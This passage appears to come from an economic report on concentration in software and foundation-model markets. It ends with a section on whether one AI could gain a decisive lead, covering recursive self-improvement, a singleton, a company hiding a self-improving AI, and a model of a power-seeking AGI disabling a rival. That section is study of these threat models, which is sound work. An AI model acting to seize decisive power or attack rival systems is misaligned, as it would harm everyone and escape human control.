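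| Market | Largest shares | HHI (effective number) | Time to settle | Leader displaced? | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop operating systems | Windows 70%, macOS 15% | 5,200 (1.9) | About 10 years | In the early 1980s, not since | Number of applications |
| Mobile operating systems | Android 72%, iOS 27% | 5,900 (1.7) | About 6 years after the iPhone | Around 2010 | Number of apps, free licences |
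| Browsers | Chrome 68%, Safari 16%, Edge 5% | 4,900 (2.0) | About 20 years | Twice | Distribution and quality |
| Search | Google 90%, Bing 4% | 8,100 (1.2) | About 10 years | In the early 2000s, not since | Quality, then defaults and scale |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,300–1,450 (about 7) | Not settled after 20 years | No | Scale and switching costs |
| CRM software | Salesforce 21%, no rival much above 6% | 450–900 (11–22) | Never concentrated to the same degree | Yes | Varied needs |

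Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Four of the six markets are far above that threshold.

### Operating systems

Microsoft's lead on the desktop dates from 1981, when it supplied the operating system for IBM's first PC. That system soon displaced CP/M, the leading system on earlier business machines. In 1999, the federal court in *United States v. Microsoft* found that rivals could not displace Windows in the same way, because users wanted the system with the most applications and developers wrote for the system with the most users. Windows had more than 70,000 applications. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its own system, OS/2 Warp, but at its peak OS/2 ran about 2,500 applications and had 10% of the market for PCs with Intel-compatible chips.

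The smartphone market settled on two operating systems. Nokia's Symbian had over 60% of smartphone sales in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. Google's Android overtook Symbian around the end of 2010, and within three years Android and Apple's iOS had over 90% of sales between them. Google gave Android to phone makers for free, so it spread to phones at every price, while Apple kept iOS for its own expensive phones. Developers were willing to write an app for two systems but rarely for a third. Microsoft paid some of them to write for Windows Phone, but Windows Phone still got only a few per cent of world sales.

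Politics helped the most successful later entrant, Huawei's HarmonyOS. US sanctions cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, and the company turned to its own system. By early 2024 HarmonyOS had overtaken iOS in Chinese smartphone sales, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

Windows has remained the most used operating system on desktops, but Android overtook it across all devices in 2017, by StatCounter's count, because people had moved much of their internet use to phones.

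### Browsers and search

Netscape had the leading browser in the mid-1990s. Microsoft then took the market by bundling Internet Explorer with Windows, and Internet Explorer had over 90% of use by the early 2000s. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and it overtook Internet Explorer in 2012. Bundling didn't protect Microsoft's lead because Chrome was a better, fast browser, and Google could reach most users by advertising it on its own search page. Most websites also worked in either browser, so people lost little by switching.

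Browsers are more concentrated if one counts lineages. In 2020 Microsoft released a version of its Edge browser built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Opera and Samsung's browser use Chromium too. Together these browsers have about 77% of use, which reduces the effective number from 2.0 to about 1.6. (Apple has required Chrome to use Apple's own engine on most iPhones, so the true number is slightly higher.)

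Google took the lead in search from older companies such as Yahoo and AltaVista, mainly by giving better results. By 2009 it handled 80% of US searches, and by 2020 nearly 90%. Judge Amit Mehta took these figures into account when he ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for distribution, mostly to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Its distribution contracts covered about half of all US searches. Google had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads if it were no longer the default.

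Mehta also compared browsers. On Edge, where Microsoft's Bing was the default, Bing got about 80% of searches. That share probably overstates the power of defaults, since people who strongly prefer Google may have left Edge for Chrome.

A field experiment with desktop users in the United States, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why defaults work. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. Google's users could easily have switched, but many either paid no attention to the default or underestimated a rival they had never tried.

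In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser and AI assistant, but let Google go on paying for default placement. He also ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. The final judgment that December limited default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026. One reason for Mehta's restraint was that AI companies seemed better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been in decades. (StatCounter's 90% leaves out questions that people now put to a chatbot instead.)

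### Cloud computing and its regulators

Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006 and still leads the market, but its lead is shrinking. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) puts its share at over 32% in 2021. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts it at 29% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the following year, Amazon's share fell to 26% while Google's rose from 13% to 16%.

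Google could gain on Amazon without taking its customers. Quarterly world spending on cloud services grew from $107 billion to $168 billion over the year, and on these figures Amazon and Google each added roughly $13 billion. Google started at less than half of Amazon's size, so the same increase raised its share and lowered Amazon's.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of existing cloud customers switch provider in a year. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%. Those ranges imply an HHI of between about 1,800 and 3,400, or an effective number of roughly three to five and a half providers, compared with seven for the world market in the table. Part of the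 gap arises because the world figures also cover the tools that customers use to build and run applications, where the CMA found lower shares.

Several things make it hard for customers to switch cloud providers. Providers charge egress fees when customers move their data to another provider. These fees are hardest on small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Each provider's services also work differently, so a customer that switches may have to rebuild software and retrain staff. Large customers often use several clouds, but generally spend most of their money with one.

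The CMA also looked at committed spend agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a certain amount, usually in return for a discount. These agreements are widespread, but the CMA concluded that rivals could profitably compete against them and that their current form did not harm competition. It was more critical of Microsoft's software licences, under which Amazon and Google sometimes paid more for Microsoft's software than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. Overall, the CMA decided that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, and the high sunk cost of data centres discouraged new entrants.

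The CMA recommended investigating whether both companies have "strategic market status", a designation that would let it impose specific rules on them. In March 2026 its board chose voluntary measures for cloud services instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes commitments from both companies to drop egress fees for customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

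*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres, starting with Google's. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds, and it has not ruled out a full investigation. It has separately proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

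In June 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", a status that brings extra legal duties. Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission had drafted a decision to give them that status.

Regulators have also given different accounts of AI's effect on cloud computing. The CMA found in 2025 that AI had yet to change competition materially and played a limited role in customers' choice of provider. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Demand for AI has helped some newcomers. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that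 CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips, went from almost no revenue to over $1.5 billion a quarter in two years. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the world's top ten in the third quarter of 2026. But the CMA had found that renting AI chips was not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, so newcomers can grow quickly in chip rental without threatening the leaders' older business.

### Business software that stayed plural

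The market for CRM software has changed leaders more than once and has never become as concentrated as search. Siebel led around 2000, and SAP led later. Salesforce, which has led since about 2012, has only about a fifth of the market.

One likely reason is that companies sell in very different ways, so a bank and a building firm may want different software. A company also gains little if other companies choose the same system. In office software, however, a common format is valuable because companies constantly send each other documents and spreadsheets. The CMA notes that Microsoft has been the key supplier of office applications for decades.

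Switching costs may even help keep the CRM market plural. A company with years of customer records in one system is reluctant to leave, whether its supplier is large or small. This reluctance protects monopolists in other markets, but in a market that starts out divided it can protect dozens of small suppliers.

Databases have stayed plural too, partly because developers use different ones for different jobs. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, over half of respondents used PostgreSQL, about 40% used MySQL and over a third used SQLite, so many used more than one. All three are free. However, the CMA found that Microsoft had significant market power over several products, including its SQL Server database, because customers were unable or unwilling to switch.

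### How far six markets can be generalised

One company dominates search, and another dominated desktop operating systems for most of their history. Two operating systems run nearly all smartphones. Browsers have one clear leader and one substantial rival, cloud computing has three large suppliers, and customer relationship management software has many.

The cost of entry does not explain these differences well, since cloud computing needs far more capital than browsers do but is much less concentrated. A browser company can serve another million users at almost no cost, while a cloud company must build more data centres, so it cannot take over the market as quickly. The most concentrated markets are those where most people want much the same thing and where popularity improves the product or pays for its distribution. Both conditions are less true of CRM.

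Leaders mostly lost their position while the market was young or when people moved to a new kind of device. The main exception is Internet Explorer, which lost to Chrome after leading for more than a decade, even though what people used browsers for had hardly changed. None of the six markets has changed leader since about 2012.

Six cases are too few to estimate the probability that AI will become similarly concentrated. Operating systems and search are famous partly because one or two companies came to dominate them, so a list of well-known cases will make concentration look more common than it is. A fairer sample would start with every kind of software on sale in, say, 1995, including accounting and hospital records software, and track how concentrated each market became.

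The cases are not independent either. Google leads in search, browsers and mobile operating systems, and used each to strengthen the others. Microsoft competes in five of the six markets and tried to compete in the sixth. The record may therefore reflect a few unusually successful companies more than software in general.

### Which precedents fit AI models

Desktop operating systems are a poor precedent for today's AI models. A program written for Windows will not run on a Mac without extra work, but a request in plain English works with any chatbot, and developers can often switch models with modest changes to their software. The precedent would become more relevant if AI agents came to depend on tools and stored histories that work with only one company's model.

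Search is a better guide to free AI assistants than to paid ones. Many people will probably use whichever assistant comes with their phone or office software, even if they could easily choose another. The CMA already plans to check whether Microsoft's customers can freely choose AI tools other than its Copilot assistant, and the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* describes draft measures to make Google's Android work properly with rival AI services. By contrast, Egan and colleagues found high turnover among paying customers, which suggests that these customers compare AI providers far more than most people compare search engines.

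The main lesson of the browser market is that counting brands can overstate the number of independent systems. Microsoft kept its browser brand but gave up its own engine because it was cheaper and safer to build on code that websites already supported. An AI company that cannot afford to train a frontier model could likewise keep its brand and customers while adapting someone else's open-weight model.

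Cloud computing's costs are the most similar to AI's. Both need enormous investment, and both need more chips as sales grow, which slows the leader's growth and leaves room for rivals. But switching is harder for cloud customers. Moving to another cloud can mean transferring years of data and rebuilding software, while a business can send its next request to a different AI model. If models remain that easy to replace, market shares could shift much faster in AI than they have in cloud computing. The CMA also expects coding agents to reduce the work of switching cloud providers, which may make it easier for cloud market shares to shift too.

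The relevance of the CRM precedent to AI depends on whether breadth makes a model perform worse. If one general model can serve a bank and a building firm equally well, smaller AI companies will lack the protection that customers' varied needs give Salesforce's rivals.

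## How concentrated the market for foundation models is now

Two companies receive most of what American businesses spend on access to AI models. A year ago, the top three together had a similar share. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, tracks spending on APIs, which let customers' software send requests to a model. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of this spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, compared with 40%, 27% and 21% a year earlier.

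In 2026, the three largest suppliers have shares of 55%, 31% and 9%, which contribute 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 to the HHI. Other suppliers share the remaining 5%, which adds at most 25, so the HHI is about 4,070 and the effective number of suppliers is about 2.5. The shares for 2025 give an HHI of roughly 2,800 and an effective number of about 3.5, so the market lost the equivalent of one equal-sized competitor in a year. The HHI is now more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines.

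Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. Its survey also covers only a small part of the market. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that Menlo surveyed about 400 US decision-makers who control more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spend on using AI each year.

Other sources measure different things. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) gives October figures from Ramp, a corporate card provider that tracks payments by more than 85,000 US businesses. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many suppliers' models, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives shares of both spending and tokens (fragments of words). Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's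 agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building and coordinating AI agents. Hale's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of consumers' use of AI assistants fell below half for the first time in June, although it still had over a billion monthly users.

| Measure | Date (2026) | Largest shares | HHI | Effective number |
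|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo) | September | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,070 | 2.5 |
| Token spending by Ramp's customers | October | Anthropic 60.5% | At least 3,660 | At most 2.7 |
| Spending through Vercel's gateway | July | Anthropic 65% | At least 4,240 | At most 2.4 |
| Tokens through Vercel's gateway | July | Anthropic 30%, DeepSeek 25%, OpenAI 13%, Google 11% | 1,800–2,000 | 5.0–5.6 |
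| Main agent platform | August | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | 1,800–2,100 | 4.7–5.6 |
| Use of AI assistants | June | ChatGPT just under 50% | 2,500–5,000 | 2–4 |

The ranges allow for different ways of dividing the remaining share, assuming no unlisted supplier is larger than the smallest one listed. The market is as concentrated as one with about two and a half equal suppliers when measured by spending, and about five when measured by tokens or by main agent platform.

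### Checking Menlo's figures

Anthropic's accounts support the direction of Menlo's estimate. Its revenue rose from $4.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to SaaStr. Over the year to the third quarter, revenue grew about twelvefold, while Menlo estimates that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold. If Menlo is roughly right about the market, Anthropic's share must have risen a lot.

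The accounts also give a rough idea of the size of the API market. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) puts the API at about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, which would be $31 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. If that is 55% of the market, the market is worth about $55 billion a year and OpenAI's share about $17 billion. Outsiders cannot easily check that last figure, because OpenAI was not disclosing its finances when *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) compared the two companies in August.

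Anthropic's share is slightly higher in Ramp's data than in Menlo's. Ramp's data come from actual transactions, but its customers include unusually many startups and technology companies, and many big companies pay through other systems.

The venture capital firm a16z surveyed large companies and found the opposite ranking, with OpenAI receiving about 56% of their spending on models. The Decoder reports that the companies expected the 2026 shares to be 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, and points out that a16z has invested in OpenAI. The a16z survey is older than Menlo's latest one and covers all spending on models, not just APIs, which may explain much of the difference, but each investor's survey ranked a company it partly owns first.

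The two surveys' results are much closer on concentration. The shares a16z's respondents expected give an HHI of about 3,500 and an effective number of about 2.8 firms, compared with 2.5 for Menlo.

Menlo's market total of $177 billion is harder to confirm than the market shares it reports. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found only $63 billion to $73 billion of revenue backed by company filings and executives' statements as of May 2026, after removing double-counted sales. Dubach calls this a conservative floor, and the market grew quickly between May and September, but Menlo's total is far higher. Menlo's figures for past years have also changed. Menlo Ventures (2025) put business spending for 2025 at $37 billion, and the new report puts it at $33 billion, perhaps because it now counts only spending on deployment.

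### Dollars, tokens and companies

Anthropic's share of spending exceeds its share of tokens mostly because its prices are higher. In July, its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for other developers' tokens on Vercel's gateway, so it had 30% of the tokens but 65% of the spending. However, Vercel calculates spending from published prices, and large customers often negotiate discounts. If Anthropic's discounts were bigger than its rivals', its true share of spending would be lower.

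A large share of tokens doesn't necessarily mean a large share of users. Menlo Ventures reports that agents now use 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and that people use only about a seventh as many. One company that leaves its agents running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive in Ramp's data. In September, the top 1% spent a median of $9,568 per employee per month on AI, about 600 times as much as the median firm. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Anthropic received more than 80% of spending on coding agents through Vercel's gateway. Anthropic's lead in spending therefore depends heavily on software development at a small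 number of companies.

VentureBeat's survey counts each enterprise once, however much it spends, and its sample leans towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. It also covers the platforms companies use to coordinate their agents, and agents on one supplier's platform can call another supplier's model. Of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's agent tools, 52 made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Marshall points out that spending data cannot show whether a company is trying out a platform or building on it.

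The survey's precise ranking is less reliable. The respondents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, with only 162 answers OpenAI's 33% could be off by about seven percentage points either way. The gap between OpenAI and Google could easily be due to chance, but the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably too large for that.

Many businesses buy from both leaders. In October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. (Because these percentages overlap, they can't be used to calculate an HHI.)

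Among consumers, by contrast, OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic in the card data that Egan and colleagues studied. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study by the web-traffic firm Similarweb, which found that use of assistants was growing quickly and splitting among several products, whereas a year earlier ChatGPT had been practically the whole market. So the consumer market has been getting less concentrated, while business spending has been getting more concentrated.

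Most of these figures cover American customers and leave out much of China's domestic market. Including it would reduce concentration, but probably not by much when measured by revenue, since China's leading AI companies earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Open-weight models: many tokens, little money

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, when they received under 4% of spending (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). In July they had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending. In August they had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). The average price per token fell by 23.2% that month (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

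Most of the early growth came from one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, whose share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July. Google's share fell from nearly 40% to 11% over the same period. DeepSeek's models are so cheap that its rise barely affected the spending figures. The jump in spending in July came from two newer Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and can do some of the work that customers used to give to closed models.

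Menlo found the same split between use and spending among larger businesses. Open models' share of use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on Menlo's report, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models should receive about 4% of spending (19 × 0.13 = 2.5, compared with 81 × 0.70 = 56.7 for closed models), which matches Menlo's figure. The shares from a year earlier imply that open models' tokens then cost about half as much as closed models' tokens, whereas they now cost less than a fifth as much.

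Vercel's 14% of spending is more than three times Menlo's 4%, most likely because their customers differ. Developers on Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code, while a large company may have contracts and approval procedures. Fortune (2026) reported that among the businesses on Ramp that buy AI, only 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. But Vercel's shares include only four open-weight developers, and no gateway can count the models that companies run on their own computers, so these figures understate the use of open models.

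Chinese developers receive 89% of what US businesses spend on open models. Moonshot's Kimi has 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, has 7%. These shares give an HHI of about 4,130 and an effective number of 2.4, so open models are about as concentrated as the API market as a whole. But open models receive only 4% of all API spending, so the Chinese developers' share of the total is about 3.6%.

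The Chinese share is much larger when measured by tokens. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that Chinese open models accounted for more than half of OpenRouter use in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. In early December they held the top three places in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Two of the three were versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the more popular version processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, six times as many as the runner-up. Counting models would make these two versions look like competitors.

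None of these sources combines a model's market share with that of the models adapted from it. If a software company adapts Kimi and sells the result under its own name, customers' payments to that company do not show up as spending on Kimi.

### How often the lead has changed

Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* puts OpenAI's share of the business market at 50% at the end of 2023. During 2024 its share fell to 34% while Anthropic's doubled from 12% to 24%, according to Menlo figures that Willison (2024) quotes. By mid-2025 Anthropic led with 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, Google with 20% and Meta's Llama with 9%.

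The lead in Menlo's figures has changed once since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Concentration fell and then rose. The effective number was at most 3.8 in 2023, based on OpenAI's 50% share and Anthropic's 12%, and about 4.6 in mid-2025. It dropped to 3.5 later in 2025 and 2.5 in 2026. Some of the drop during 2025 may come from a change in measurement, because Menlo described the earlier shares as usage and the later ones as spending.

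How often the lead has changed elsewhere depends on the product:

- **Spending on OpenRouter.** OpenAI passed Anthropic in the week of 7 September 2026, for the first time since February 2024.
- **Businesses on Ramp.** Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by May 2026, with 41% of businesses to OpenAI's 39%, and was still ahead in October.
- **Tokens on Vercel's gateway.** Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* had Google in first place in April, but Anthropic led in June and July.
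- **Open models.** Tunguz describes DeepSeek losing its early lead on OpenRouter to MiniMax and Kimi around the end of 2025, before releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself changed the order again.
- **Consumer assistants.** ChatGPT has led since its release.

In VentureBeat's survey, Microsoft was the leading agent platform in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. But the sample changed each time, so these switches probably have more to do with who answered than with what companies did.

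The leader in a concentrated market can still change quickly, as it did in image generation on Vercel's gateway. In June, OpenAI produced 53% of the images and Google 39%. In July, Google led with 45% to OpenAI's 42%. Together they produced 92% of the images in June and 87% in July, and the effective number of companies was about 2.3 and 2.6 respectively.

Spending on Vercel's gateway has been far more stable. Anthropic has received more than 60% of it in every month on record, even though 81% of the tokens in July went through models that weren't on the gateway six months earlier. Newer models replace older ones within months, but a company can keep its lead by releasing the replacements before a rival does.

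### What the shares can reveal about the long run

As in cloud computing, growth alone can change market shares. Suppose API spending grew 5.4-fold, as Menlo's total did, so that every $100 last year became $540. Anthropic's sales would have risen from $40 to $297 and Google's from $21 to about $49. Google's share would have fallen by more than half even though its sales more than doubled. Anthropic could have reached a 55% share by winning 58% of the new spending, without taking any existing customers from competitors.

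Evidence on how many customers switch suppliers is mixed. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports Menlo's mid-2025 finding that only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Vercel's customers seem to switch much more. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models, though some presumably moved between models from the same company.

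Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, had to withdraw it on 12 June because of a US export-control order, and brought it back on 1 July. Daily use on Vercel's gateway then returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used the model in July had not used it before. The model had been available for only a few days before the withdrawal, so few teams had had time to become dependent on it.

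Slower growth would make changes in market share more informative, because suppliers would have to win more of their sales from each other. Growth may already be slowing. Total AI spending on Ramp rose by 1.65% in October, and at that rate it would grow about 22% in a year. If customers are loyal, market shares should now start to settle. Rijo reports one sign of loyalty: the proportion of new users of Claude's website who were still using it six months later rose from 25% to 45%. That could mean that memory and habit are starting to tie people to one assistant, or that the product got better.

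Even a large lead is fragile when a few companies do most of the spending. The heaviest spenders in Ramp's data are 1% of businesses, or about 850 companies, and Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Because these companies are similar, they may well make the same choice at the same time. If they moved a quarter of what they spend on OpenAI and Anthropic to a new supplier, the two would lose a fifth of their revenue from Ramp's customers.

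Four years of data is too little to show whether any company's dominance will last, because the software markets with clear leaders took 6 to 20 years to settle. 岳 reports that even Deedy Das of Menlo, which would gain if Anthropic stayed ahead, thinks no lead is permanent while new models keep arriving.

An effective number of 2.5 is also compatible with the three to six frontier developers that costs seem to allow, because the companies differ in size. Whether the smaller ones can grow matters more for the long run. Musk's SpaceXAI grew from 4.1% to 6.3% of businesses on Ramp in October, and Kharazian expects it to join OpenAI and Anthropic in a three-way race. However, payment data cannot show whether SpaceXAI's prices cover its costs.

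## Whether one system could pull ahead for good

Anthropic receives over half of what American businesses spend on API access, but that doesn't let it stop OpenAI or Google from building a better model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered a much stronger lead, a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals together. The holder could decline to use this advantage, or could use it to create a singleton by force. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be an AI, a world government or a company that controls a sufficiently powerful AI. Governments could also create a singleton by agreement, without any of them having a decisive lead.

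### How self-improvement could widen a lead

Followers usually catch up with a technological leader because copying is easier than inventing. That might change once AI does much of the research that improves AI, a feedback loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. A better model would speed up the research, which would produce a still better model, so a company that started slightly earlier could widen its lead over slower rivals.

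In a draft paper on how many superintelligent AIs to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example of Bostrom's. A project takes a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and it starts six months before its nearest rival. Progress is slow for the first nine months. Then the AI takes over most of the work of improving itself and reaches superintelligence three months later. At that point, the rival's progress would not speed up for another three months.

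Whether a lead grows in this way depends on the returns to research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses the equation that economists usually use:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is an AI's capability, k sets the speed, and r describes how the rate of improvement depends on capability. If r is 1, an AI twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, returns diminish and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, returns increase and capability becomes infinite in a finite time, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

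Suppose two developers both start at a capability of 1 and follow this equation with k equal to 1 per year, but one starts three months after the other. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the rival's.

| Returns | r | Lead when the rival starts | When the leader reaches 20 | When the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Constant | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
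| Increasing | 2 | 1.33 | 6 | 26 |

Constant returns can also produce a huge lead if growth is fast enough. The ratio of the leader's capability to its rivals' is then 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. If rivals are three months behind, the leader is only 19% more capable when capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable when it doubles every month and about 8,000 times as capable when it doubles every week. A lead therefore becomes overwhelming if returns increase for long enough, or if the doubling time is much shorter than the lag.

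A short lead could matter even without explosive growth. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. A rival three months behind would then lack progress that used to take two and a half years.

Ord is more sceptical about runaway growth. Each trip round the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time, and capability can approach infinity only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. An AI might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but a better method for the first stage of training takes months to put into practice, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI shortened the loop, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off.

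If every developer faced the same limit on capability, a rival three months behind would reach it about three months after the leader. Even an enormous technical lead could therefore be temporary, unless the leader used it to stop the others before they caught up.

### Whether research pays back enough

Two effects reduce the returns to research. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and new ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. In a standard model that Ord describes, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, which gives:

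r = 1 + λ − β

A λ of 1 means no duplication, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. (A in this model is efficiency, so a lead of 26 to 1 would mean getting 26 times as much AI labour from the same chips. That would not necessarily make the AI better at everything.)

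*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a roughly even chance that AI research by AI would lead to accelerating progress. It bases this on estimates from several kinds of software, in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance. But those estimates come from human research, and AI systems doing the research might run out of easy improvements sooner.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measured how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

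- **The return to research.** They put this at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort going into research have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the least certain of the three. With the other values, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

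Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

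Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the gain per point would be only 4%. But the average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. AI's contribution seems to be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

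A shortage of computing power could still hold the loop back, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached opposite answers with two models. Extra thinking could largely replace extra computing power in the first model, but could hardly replace any in the second, which allows for experiments that grow along with the largest AI models. Their data were limited, and the question remains open.

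Human labour could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks in which more work on one cannot easily make up for too little work on another. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If humans still have to choose which experiments to run, a million extra AI programmers may add little.

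Cunningham and colleagues also warn that progress could accelerate only in narrow skills, such as optimising code, where a computer can check the result. A company might then pull far ahead in mathematics and software without gaining a similar lead in politics or war. But they think even a small gap in technical skill between companies could turn into a large gap in power.

The leading companies' released models are nearly level, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. A company with a one-month head start would have a tenfold lead only if its AI doubled in capability about every nine days. By comparison, the efficiency of AI algorithms has been doubling about every seven or eight months.

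But a company whose AI had begun to improve itself rapidly might keep it for internal use, so public scores would be a poor guide to the real gap when that gap mattered most.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what happens if the first powerful AI tries to disable the second. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) unusually narrowly, as general AI that plans strategically and seeks power. Their lag-attack-defence model uses four lengths of time:

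- **Takeoff time** runs from an AGI's creation until it is acting autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence.
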